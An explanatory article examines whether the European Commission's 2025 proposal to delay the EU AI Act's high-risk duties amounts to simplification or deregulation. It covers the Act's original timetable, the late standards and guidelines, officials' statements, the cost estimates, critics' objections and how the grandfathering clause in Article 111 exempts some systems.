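# The dispute over whether delaying the EU AI Act is simplification or deregulation

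## What did the AI Act require, and what did the Commission propose to delay?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its duties depend on the risk an AI system poses. A few uses are illegal, most carry no duties, and "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, may go on sale only if the developer meets a long list of conditions. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said this was not a step back from Europe's safeguards. Consumer groups, digital-rights groups and some members of the European Parliament called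 it deregulation. Parliament and the member states passed an amended version, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

Whether a delay simplifies a law or weakens it depends on what the law demanded in the first place, and of whom.

### The Act's structure and its original timetable

An EU regulation can be in force, meaning it exists as law, well before its duties apply and anyone has to follow them. The AI Act's original Article 113, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), phased in the Act's duties on four dates between February 2025 and August 2027.

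The Act's bans took effect first, on 2 February 2025. According to a European Commission FAQ, the main bans cover certain kinds of social scoring, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, predicting crimes from profiling alone, and reading the emotions of employees or students except for medical or safety reasons. The Act sets no duties for minimal-risk systems. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would be in this category.

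The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models underlying products such as ChatGPT or Gemini. This chapter applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine the companies that provide these models started a year later. The Act also requires companies to be transparent, for instance by telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and making AI-generated content detectable as such. These transparency duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

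The rest of the dispute is mostly about the rules for high-risk systems, which the law firm Slaughter and May counts among the most onerous in the Act. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Duties for these systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Annex I lists those product laws, and makers of these systems had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

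### What the high-risk rules demand

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has much the longer list. It must:

- run a risk management process and keep it going after the sale;
- train and test the system on data that meet quality criteria, and look for bias in them;
- write technical documentation, and build the system so that it keeps logs;
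- design it so that a person can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure;
- give deployers instructions for use;
- keep a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named people responsible for all of the above;
- put the system through a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database if it is an Annex III system;
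- monitor it once it is on the market, and report serious incidents.

For most Annex III systems, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, but an outside body may have to do it for biometric systems.

The deployer's main duties are in Article 26. A deployer must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. Employers must tell staff before using a high-risk system on them. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

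Much of this is general language that doesn't specify, for example, how accurate a system must be. Harmonised standards, technical documents that the Commission requests from Europe's standards bodies, were meant to fill in the detail. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. According to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. A year before the duties were due to apply, none of the standards was finished.

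### How the proposed delay would have worked

The European Commission responded with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill that amends the Act in about thirty places. (In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a bill that amends many rules at once.) A single new point in Article 113 sets out the delay, which has three parts.

The Commission would first have to confirm formally that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The bill's examples of such measures are harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself). The bill does not specify which of these must exist before the Commission may decide, so "available" did not necessarily mean that every standard was finished.

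Duties for Annex III systems would start 6 months after the decision, and duties for Annex I systems 12 months after it.

Last, even without a decision, the Annex III duties start by 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties by 2 August 2028. For an Annex III system, they therefore start six months after the decision or on 2 December 2027, whichever comes first.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start under the proposal |
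|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | No change, except six extra months to mark AI-generated content for systems already on sale |
| High-risk, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |

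The proposal would have delayed Annex III duties by at most 16 months and Annex I duties by at most 12. The delay would have been shortest if the Commission had taken its decision as soon as the bill became law, in the summer of 2026. Annex III duties would then have started about six months late and Annex I duties roughly on time. Such an early decision was very unlikely, given the state of the standards.

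Member states asked the Commission why it did not simply move the dates. In slides from December 2025, *AI Omnibus* (2025), the Commission argued that the old timetable had not matched the time that preparations really took, and that a trigger would tie the rules to the arrival of the tools. It added that a decision on Annex III systems would be pointless after 2 June 2027, since the long-stop date is six months later anyway. By the same arithmetic, the limit for Annex I is 2 August 2027. Parliament and the member states were not persuaded by the trigger, and the law they adopted has fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

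The delay affects more of the Act than the amendment alone suggests. It covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Section 1 contains the definition of a high-risk system. The Commission explained in the slides that no AI system counts as high-risk until that section applies. Until then, duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that classification, including those under the right to an explanation in Article 86, have no practical effect, even if their own start date has passed.

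### One CV-screening tool, two outcomes

Suppose a software company is building a tool that scores CVs and ranks them for employers. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. The company plans to start selling it on 1 June 2027.

Under the original Act, the duties start on a fixed date, 2 August 2026, and the tool has to meet them on the day it goes on sale.

Under the Commission's proposal, if an early decision came on, for example, 1 October 2026, the duties would apply six months later, on 1 April 2027, before the tool comes out. The company would have to complete its bias checks, documentation and conformity assessment before the first sale. An employer that buys the tool would have to put a trained person in charge of it and tell applicants about it. An applicant rejected in July 2027 could ask what part the tool played in the decision.

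Without a decision, the duties start on 2 December 2027. The tool goes on sale in June without any of these steps, and the applicant in July has no claim under the high-risk rules, though data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. The company mostly does not have to catch up in December, because a grandfathering clause in Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The Commission's bill ties that clause to the later dates and makes clear that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If the company has lawfully sold one copy before the date, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards with no extra certification. Only a tool intended for public authorities has to comply regardless, by 2 August 2030.

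For this company, the eight-month difference between a start date of 1 April and one of 2 December 2027 determines whether the duties apply from launch or perhaps never. "Never" is the extreme case, because software changes often and a significant redesign would end the exemption. A late decision, for example on 1 September 2027, would make no difference, because six months later would be March 2028, after the long-stop date of 2 December 2027.

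### Why it had to pass before August 2026

A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, adopt the same text. Each settles on its own version, and the two then negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings known as trilogues. The existing law applies until the new text takes effect, so the high-risk duties would start as planned on 2 August 2026 unless the new text was adopted by then, as Slaughter and May pointed out.

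Eight months is a short time for this procedure. Early in 2026, Isabelle Roccia, who heads the European side of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described a timetable that Parliament officials had shared. Companies might not know their deadline until May and, optimistically, the new law would apply from late July. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia called the situation "clunky and uncertain". That seems fair, because the Commission had asked for urgency for the sake of legal certainty, but for half a year its proposal left companies preparing for two deadlines at once.

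The optimistic date was correct. The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, six days before the deadline.

### Two proposals with nearly the same name

The Commission published two omnibus bills on the same day. The Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, amends the AI Act and makes a small change to civil aviation rules. The second bill, COM(2025) 837, here called the "data omnibus", amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Data Act, and the rules on cookies and on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Parliament and the Council can pass either bill without the other.

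The European Commission's announcement, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), presented the two proposals as a single "new digital omnibus" covering AI, cybersecurity and data. Maria Niestadt's briefing for members of Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also uses "the digital omnibus" for both. Critics had grouped the subjects too, in a public letter cited by Niestadt. Civil society groups and trade unions sent it shortly before the proposals were published, demanding a halt to "any attempts to reopen the GDPR, ePrivacy framework, AI Act" and other digital rights laws.

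As a result, people often quote criticism of one bill as if it were criticism of the other. Slaughter and May describes the data protection changes as the more controversial part, so people tend to count anger about the GDPR against the AI timetable. An objection to the new cookie rules, for example, has no bearing on when a CV-screening tool must comply. The AI bill does touch on data protection, in a clause on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. But a quotation about "the omnibus" needs checking to see which bill it refers to before it counts for either side.

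### Simplification and deregulation

Simplification means achieving the same protection with less effort, while deregulation means reducing protection. One clear simplification in the AI bill would let organisations that want to carry out conformity assessments file one application where they might otherwise need two, with the same scrutiny. Dropping the human oversight requirement would clearly be deregulation, but nobody proposed it.

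The Commission has not always been careful to distinguish simplification from deregulation. When it presented its first omnibus package on 26 February 2025, Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said the agenda was "not about deregulation", as Eunews reported. By October, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was telling a summit in Copenhagen that Europe needed both simplification and deregulation. Apostolos Thomadakis, a researcher at the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports her remark in *The EU is walking the fine line between simplification and deregulation* (2025), a commentary on financial and sustainability rules that found her candour welcome but risky. Thomadakis distinguishes the terms much as above, with simplification concerning how to reach an agreed goal and deregulation reopening the question of whether to reach it.

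Most amendments are less clear-cut than one form instead of two, and for those it helps to check four things:

- What must be done?
- Who must do it?
- From when?
- Who enforces it?

These checks are only an aid to reading, and no EU institution uses them as a test. They are useful because an amendment can change one of the four answers and leave the other three alone. For example, the bill also moves the supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, which changes who enforces the duties but leaves the duties as they were.

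On its face, the delay changes only when the rules start to apply. That was the Commission's position, and the bill's explanatory memorandum states that the amendments affect neither the scope of the regulated systems nor the requirements for them. But because of the grandfathering clause, a later start date also shrinks the group of systems that ever have to comply, as the CV-screening tool shows.

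Thomadakis's commentary does not settle the question either. He lists "broad delays" among the changes that fail his own test, which is stricter than the four checks and requires evidence of net benefit. But he accepts delays where the tools for compliance are missing, provided that they end automatically on a date announced in advance, and the AI bill had two such dates.

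## What did Virkkunen claim, and how strong was the Commission's case?

Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the Commission, presented both omnibus bills to the press in Brussels on Wednesday, 19 November 2025. The "no step back" line comes from that press conference, though "step back" seems to be a reporter's phrase. It appears as a paraphrase in See.mv's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, an undated repost of a story by the Turkish broadcaster TRT. The story quotes her directly as saying "This is not about backing down from the rules", and she goes on to say that standards, specifications and guidelines should be in place before the high-risk rules apply. The Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos has "rolling back" instead of "backing down" in the same sentence. The TRT story also contains errors, such as dating the AI Act's approval to 2025, a year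 late, so it is safer to cite Virkkunen for the sense of her remarks than for the exact words.

Virkkunen's meaning is fairly clear. According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, she told the same press conference that the standards were behind schedule and that the Commission stood "firmly behind our high standards for privacy, fairness and security". Inayatullah (2025) reported in *EU proposes softening AI and data privacy regulations* that she also called for "immediate steps to get rid of regulatory clutter", referring to the whole package, including cookie banners. To Vima, citing Reuters, attributes the line "Simplification is not deregulation" to an unnamed Commission official at a briefing, not to Virkkunen.

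On 20 January 2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that the Commission was "fully committed to the effective implementation and enforcement of our rules", according to a copy of the plenary speeches on the website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts. She was speaking in a debate on sexualised deepfakes, prompted by images that people had made with the chatbot Grok. She mentioned only the AI Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models. None of these are high-risk rules, so her promise has little bearing on the delay. She did not mention that the Commission's bill would give providers of generators already on sale six more months to mark their output as AI-made.

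When Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May 2026, Virkkunen said it would make innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", The Stack reported in *EU kicks AI Act's strictest regs down the road*.

Virkkunen argued that the duties would stay the same and only their start date would move, because support tools were missing.

### How the Commission came round to a delay

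Virkkunen had given the same reason five months before the proposal. At a meeting of EU ministers in early June 2025, she said that if standards and guidelines came too late, the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Andrews, who quotes her in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, dates the meeting to 5 June, while Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, says she spoke on 6 June.

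Several governments wanted more than the possibility of a delay. Jan Kavalirek, Czechia's deputy industry minister, suggested a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Poland also raised the idea of a pause, and Germany was open to an extension. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López, supported simpler rules but warned that simplification must not turn into deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said. The Commission's November proposal was close to López's idea, since it would have tied the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which is closer to stopping the clock.

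In between, the Commission denied that any of this was coming. On 4 July its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period" and no pause, IAPP reported. In September Virkkunen said she opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, though she insisted that the standards be ready and the national authorities in place. On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table". Kroet notes in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* that Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, had called for a pause the week before.

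The Commission's public position changed within about ten days. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) still reported that the draft contained no shift in the AI rules. On 11 November, at the Web Summit in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the standards were missing and that "they need to be ready one year before the next phase". She would not confirm a pause, but Kroet's *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* described drafts then circulating that would have delayed fines until August 2027. By 18 November, France and Germany backed the plan, Armangau and Genovese (2025) reported from a summit in Berlin. The Commission published it the next day.

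These statements can all be reconciled if read narrowly. When Regnier spoke, the next duties due were those for general-purpose models, and they started on time in August 2025. Volman ruled out an "overall" moratorium, and the November bill postponed only one part of the Act, though it was the most demanding part. Virkkunen's condition also stayed the same. In June she said a delay was possible if the standards were late, and in August the standards bodies missed their second deadline.

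A company that relied on what the Commission said in September would have planned for August 2026, then learned in November that the date would probably change. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, had offered a different explanation in June, telling Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided", with camps fighting each other. Companies and the US government were also pressing for a delay during these months, so the state of the standards cannot by itself explain why the Commission acted when it did.

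### Same duties, later date

The duties under the high-risk rules do stay the same. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys found no change to the Act's risk categories or to the substantive obligations for high-risk systems. The provider of a CV-screening tool would face nearly the same list of duties in December 2027 as in August 2026.

Virkkunen's claim is less true of the Act as a whole. Since February 2025 the Act has required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI have a "sufficient level" of knowledge about it, or AI literacy. The European Commission wanted to end that duty, and described the replacement as "an encouragement, not an enforceable obligation" in *Omnibus VII* (2025), slides it showed member states on 1 December. This does not make Virkkunen's claim false, because the claim was about the high-risk rules, but it should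 not be applied to the whole bill.

The claim that only the date moves is accurate for the wording of the duties, but less accurate for which systems they cover, because of the grandfathering clause.

### Were the support tools missing?

Yes, and the Commission was partly to blame.

The standards come from two European bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC). Andrews reported in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that in early 2026 they were aiming to finish by the end of the year, months after the original start date. Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission's technology department, told Parliament's civil liberties committee on 26 January, "These standards are not ready".

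Part of the reason is that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the Act did not have its final text until June 2024. For the first year, the experts were working out technical details for a law that was still being negotiated. The Commission issued a further request in 2025. The timetable was also tight from the start. Zenner told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the Act's deadlines left too little time to develop technical standards for such a fast-moving technology. The Commission therefore has a good argument that the old dates were unrealistic, but that was also a reason not to accept them in the first place.

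The Commission writes the guidelines itself, however. Article 6 of the Act, quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*, required it to publish, "no later than 2 February 2026", guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, with a comprehensive list of examples. A company first needs to know whether its system is high-risk, since everything else depends on that.

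The Commission missed the date. It said it was still working through months of feedback and hoped to publish a draft by the end of February, but then postponed that too, as CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reported. The draft appeared on 19 May, fifteen weeks late and less than eleven weeks before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act as an adviser in Parliament, was scathing about this, telling Andrews that the Article 6 guidelines were the one thing fixed from the beginning: "It's just not there, and it is supposed to give clarity." She also thought the Commission seemed to put more effort into the omnibus than into meeting the Act's requirements, though that is hard to prove from outside. Still, the sequence is awkward for the Commission, which proposed a delay in November, citing missing guidance, and then failed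 to deliver guidance that the law required in February.

Many member states were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act, a reason for delay that Virkkunen's best-known sentence leaves out. Euronews (2025) listed slow implementation by member states first among the Commission's explanations on the day of the proposal. A set of European Commission slides from two days later, also called *Omnibus VII* (2025), lists late national authorities next to late standards. A Council of the EU paper adds that member states were slow to designate the bodies that carry out outside conformity assessments. These are real obstacles, but the proposed trigger depended on standards, specifications and guidelines, so a government's failure to appoint a regulator would not have held it up.

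### Where the standards and guidelines stand

In June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) still gave "towards the end of 2026" as the timing for many of the standards. The consultation on the draft high-risk guidelines closed on 23 June. When Duball described the draft in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission had set no date for a final version.

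If standards must be ready a year before the rules apply, going by Virkkunen's remark in Lisbon, those for Annex III systems would be due by 2 December 2026. Finishing them at the end of that year would miss the deadline by a few weeks, which is tolerable, but another six-month delay would put companies close to where they were in 2025. This time, the law fixes the dates when the rules apply, whether or not the standards are ready.

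Eight days after Lisbon, the Commission proposed that Annex III duties start six months after it had confirmed that the tools were available. This would give a company making a CV-screening tool half the one year of preparation that Virkkunen had just called necessary.

In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied both omnibus bills, the European Commission promised guidance beyond the classification guidelines. It would cover the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, what counts as a substantial modification, incident reporting and monitoring after sale, and would be accompanied by a template for assessing the impact on fundamental rights. According to the same document, stakeholders had repeatedly told the Commission that simplification was often "less about modifying the rules, and more about providing clarity on their application".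 That supports Virkkunen's point that companies need guidance, but it also suggests that much of what they wanted did not require a new law.

### Could firms have complied without them?

In mid-December 2025, member states asked the European Commission what would happen if the harmonised standards were still unfinished on 2 December 2027. The Commission replied that the standards are voluntary and that providers can meet the high-risk obligations without them. It planned to publish guidelines well before that date as an interim measure.

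This is legally correct, but it weakens the case for delay more than the Commission may have intended. If providers can comply without standards in December 2027, they could in principle have done so in August 2026. The difference between the two dates would be the guidelines, which the Commission was responsible for writing.

In practice, complying without a standard is harder. The company with the CV-screening tool can still test for bias, keep logs, write the documentation and train its staff. But it can't know whether its way of measuring bias will satisfy a regulator, or whether a standard published a year later will use a different measure and force it to start again. Without the legal presumption that a harmonised standard brings, it also has to make the whole argument for its compliance itself. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do that, but a firm of twenty people may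 well decide to wait or not to launch.

The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) that missing guidance and standards had made the old date of August 2026 "unrealistic for many businesses". Law firms have clients who favour delays, but the same article told clients to start work now, because eighteen months is not long to audit systems, set up risk management and prepare documentation. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, spoke of "significant uncertainty" over how to comply, which is a weaker claim than saying compliance was impossible.

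Complying on time might have been impossible for some providers, however hard they tried. Providers that need an outside assessment depend on approved assessment bodies, and in its November slides the European Commission warned that there might be too few of these bodies when the rules start.

The argument is weakest for deployers. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell job applicants that software is helping to rank them, or to put a trained person in charge of the tool. The bill postponed these duties along with the provider's. One practical defence is that an employer has to know whether its tool is high-risk and needs usable instructions from the provider. That is a reason to wait for the classification guidelines and the provider, but the employer could have told applicants about the tool in the meantime. The Commission could have proposed an earlier date for such duties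 but did not.

So the missing tools justify some delay, particularly for small providers and those that need outside assessment, but they do not show that the delay had to last sixteen months or cover every high-risk duty. The Commission itself did not treat the tools as indispensable. On 1 December it told member states that the rules would apply on the end dates whether or not the standards, specifications and guidelines were fully available, according to its slides.

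### Up to €5 billion in savings

The Commission also made an economic case. In its *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers on the proposals, it estimated that the changes to data, AI and cybersecurity law would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. This is part of a wider goal of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, before the end of 2029. A much larger figure from the same announcement, €150 billion a year, concerns a separate proposal for digital "business wallets" and assumes that every company in the EU adopts one.

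The €5 billion covers both omnibus bills. Where the Commission gave amounts for single measures in its Q&A and slides, they were for the data omnibus:

| Measure | Estimated saving | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions from rules on switching cloud provider | About €1.5 billion, once | Data omnibus |
| Simpler cookie rules | More than €800 million a year | Data omnibus |
| One portal for reporting cyber incidents | About €41.5 million a year | Data omnibus |
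| Narrower duty to share data with public bodies | About €20 million a year | Data omnibus |

Three years of cookie savings plus the cloud exemptions would come to about €3.9 billion, most of the €5 billion total. But the Q&A describes that total as "one-off", which does not obviously fit with savings that recur every year.

The Commission estimated, for example, that a single portal for reporting cyber incidents would save €41.5 million a year, or about €260 per organisation. It took the roughly 160,000 organisations that must report incidents under the EU's main cybersecurity directive and assumed that the portal would halve their reporting costs. The method is simple and reasonably transparent, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that costs would halve. The Commission called that assumption conservative and thought the portal could cut reporting by up to 80%.

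The Q&A gives no amount in euros for the AI bill. It says that the measures should reduce compliance costs and that 8,250 more companies would get concessions previously reserved for smaller ones. When member states asked how much one of the AI amendments would save companies, the European Commission referred them to the estimates in its staff working document. It also told them that its AI Office would need 53 more full-time posts for its new supervisory role, compared with 117 if national authorities kept the work.

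It would be odd to count a delay as a saving. A company that does the same conformity assessment sixteen months later has mostly postponed the cost. It saves money permanently if the grandfathering clause covers its product, but only by avoiding checks that the Act was meant to require. The one real efficiency is that a company that waits for the standards does not have to do the work twice, which is a good argument for the delay. The Council of the EU paper similarly warns that late standards and guidance could significantly raise compliance costs.

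*The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, an analysis of both bills by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" because negative effects could outweigh the savings. For instance, some amendments could create loopholes and new legal uncertainty. The criticism is of the whole package, but it also applies to the AI timetable, since the delay removes any benefit the high-risk rules would have brought between August 2026 and December 2027. One such benefit, which is hard to value in euros, is that a rejected job applicant could ask for an explanation.

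### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment before it proposes a law with significant effects. The assessment compares several options, including doing nothing, and sets out who gains and loses from each. For the two omnibus bills, the Commission published a staff working document instead.

The Commission reasoned that the changes were merely technical and so needed no impact assessment. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, wrote that this reasoning could not be accepted "under any circumstances". It argued that the Commission was using a procedure for small technical fixes to make far-reaching changes. Its position paper covers both bills and does not single out the AI timetable.

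In its staff document, the Commission answered that the amendments "remain technical in their nature" and keep the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. It also said it had consulted widely, through three public consultations, a call for evidence, a panel of small businesses and a series of meetings with stakeholders.

The Commission did consult stakeholders, and more than forty of the roughly 150 pages in its staff document cover what they said. About five pages estimate the impacts of the AI amendments, and two discuss whether the amendments preserve the Act's objectives. That is little analysis for a decision to postpone the most demanding part of the Act.

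The word "technical" is harder to defend. *A Digital Omnibus*, a study by Skiotytė and others for Parliament's internal market committee, covers AI as well as data and privacy, and separates the package's administrative simplification from what it calls "more substantive recalibration of safeguards". Although a later start date looks technical on paper, its effect on people depends on how many systems would reach the market before December 2027 and then stay exempt. An impact assessment is meant to answer that kind of factual question.

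Critics of the omnibus could point to a recent finding against the Commission. On 27 November 2025, eight days after the Commission published the bills, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how it had prepared three other sets of urgent proposals. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* (2025) lists them as the first omnibus (on corporate sustainability rules), a package on farm policy, and proposals against migrant smuggling. The Commission had not properly justified the urgency to the public or documented why it departed from its own law-making rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*. It had also cut one consultation to less than 24 hours over a weekend, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points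 to procedural shortcomings in Commission’s drafting*.

The Commission has said those rules are not legally binding. Anjinho answered that EU institutions should follow the rules they set for themselves.

Her finding does not cover the digital omnibus. In the earlier cases the Commission relied on urgency, while for the digital bills it argued mainly that the changes were technical, and it held public consultations first. Each time, it skipped the full impact assessment and asked lawmakers to move quickly. There was little time to do one for the AI bill before August 2026. That bill was already in the last stage of negotiations when the Jacques Delors Centre published its analysis, but the think tank suggested that Parliament could still ask for an impact assessment of the data omnibus.

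## Why did critics call a delay deregulation?

Critics called the plan deregulation before the Commission published it. On 12 November 2025, a week before Virkkunen's press conference, BEUC (2025) wrote to her and to Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, about press reports of the plan. BEUC is the European Consumer Organisation, an umbrella for more than 40 national consumer groups. Part of the letter is headed "Deregulation without simplification". BEUC used the same heading in its 16 December letter to the member states, *Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025).

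On 13 November, 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed reopening the GDPR and the AI Act, according to *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) by the European Network Against Racism, one of the signatories. They too were working from leaks. Their open letter, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, objects to "delaying key elements like penalties for selling dangerous AI systems". Drafts circulating that week did postpone fines, but the published bill went further and postponed the duties themselves.

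### What the critics said about the AI Act

On the day of the proposal, Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, said that it "can only be read as deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", referring to both bills. The quotation comes from BEUC's press release *EU’s plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025), which is mostly about personal data and covers the AI Act in half a sentence.

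BEUC's case against the delay, set out in its February position paper *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is largely about transparency. Until the high-risk duties start, nobody has to tell a consumer that a high-risk system helped make a decision about her, so she can't ask for an explanation or complain. BEUC adds that this weakens even the Act's bans, because people can't challenge a banned practice they have no way of noticing.

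The paper wrongly treats the Act's separate transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content as part of the delay, though most of those duties kept their original date.

BEUC's demands were also milder than its headlines. It asked lawmakers to reconsider the delay, and welcomed a larger role for the AI Office if the office got the staff to match. It also said any extension should be "unconditional, strictly limited in time, and non-renewable", with notice and explanation duties starting on the original date.

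European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, devoted one paragraph of its press release *Commission’s Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025) to the AI Act. EDRi complained that the bill "delays the high risk requirements without a clear timeline". This is half right, because the bill set the latest possible start dates, but nobody could know the actual date until the Commission decided. EDRi's more serious accusation, that companies could exempt themselves from the rules, is about registration and classification, not the delay.

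The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wanted the Commission to withdraw the whole package. According to ETUC's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025), the bill would weaken the high-risk rules, "including in workplaces", by delaying them and reducing oversight. Unions had good reason to single out these rules. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) lists the employment tools they cover, which include software for evaluating performance, allocating tasks, monitoring workers and deciding on promotion or dismissal. The delay affects existing employees as well as applicants. The ETUC also cited the European Ombudsman's finding of maladministration from the day before, but this was weaker support because the finding concerned three earlier sets of proposals. Later, when Parliament voted on its version of the bill, the industrial union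 federation industriAll Europe published a statement that described the vote as another reason for a separate law on AI at work.

### Quotations that belong to the other bill

Some criticism of the plans was about privacy rather than the AI delay. Max Schrems, who founded the Austrian privacy group noyb, that week called the plans "the biggest attack on European's digital rights in years", which The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025) quotes in a passage on cookies and the GDPR. Digital Watch's *EU proposal sparks alarm over weakened privacy rules* reports his comments on loopholes around personal data. The letter that noyb wrote with EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticises changes to the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *Noyb believes European Commission is jeopardising fundamental rights of European citizens*.

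Other statements mix the two bills. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model, or charged a higher insurance premium because of a prediction about their health, "all without their knowledge or consent". Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes him in a passage about letting AI use previously restricted data. His warning covers bias and knowledge, which fall under the high-risk rules, and consent, which falls under data protection law.

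In Amnesty International's *Digital omnibus proposals will tear apart accountability on digital rights*, Damini Satija of Amnesty Tech said the package would make it harder to "detect and challenge" automated decisions about benefits, jobs and education. Her criticism applies fairly well to the delay, since the postponed duties include notifying people of such decisions and explaining them. Her statement also concerns people's control over their data, so only part of it is about the delay.

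BEUC linked the two bills more carefully in its December letter. The data omnibus would let companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent. BEUC argued that if this started while the high-risk duties were still delayed, data protection would weaken with no binding AI rules to compensate. The argument is sound, but it applies only if both bills pass.

### Systems that may never have to comply

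The best argument for calling the delay "deregulation" concerns Article 111, the grandfathering clause. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, collected it in April from three critics, including the former negotiator Laura Caroli. The November statements by BEUC, EDRi and the ETUC do not include this argument.

The clause exempts most systems that are on the market before the high-risk duties begin, and the bill moved that cut-off along with the start dates, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s proposal to revise the EU’s AI rules* explains. Annex III systems that come on the market between 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027 had to comply from their first day under the old dates, but may never have to under the new ones. Caroli gave the example of a hiring system, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

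For those systems, the bill removes the duties rather than postponing them, unless something later restores them. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, because Article 111 applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers under the Act. An employer that uses an exempt tool is therefore also exempt from the deployer's duties.

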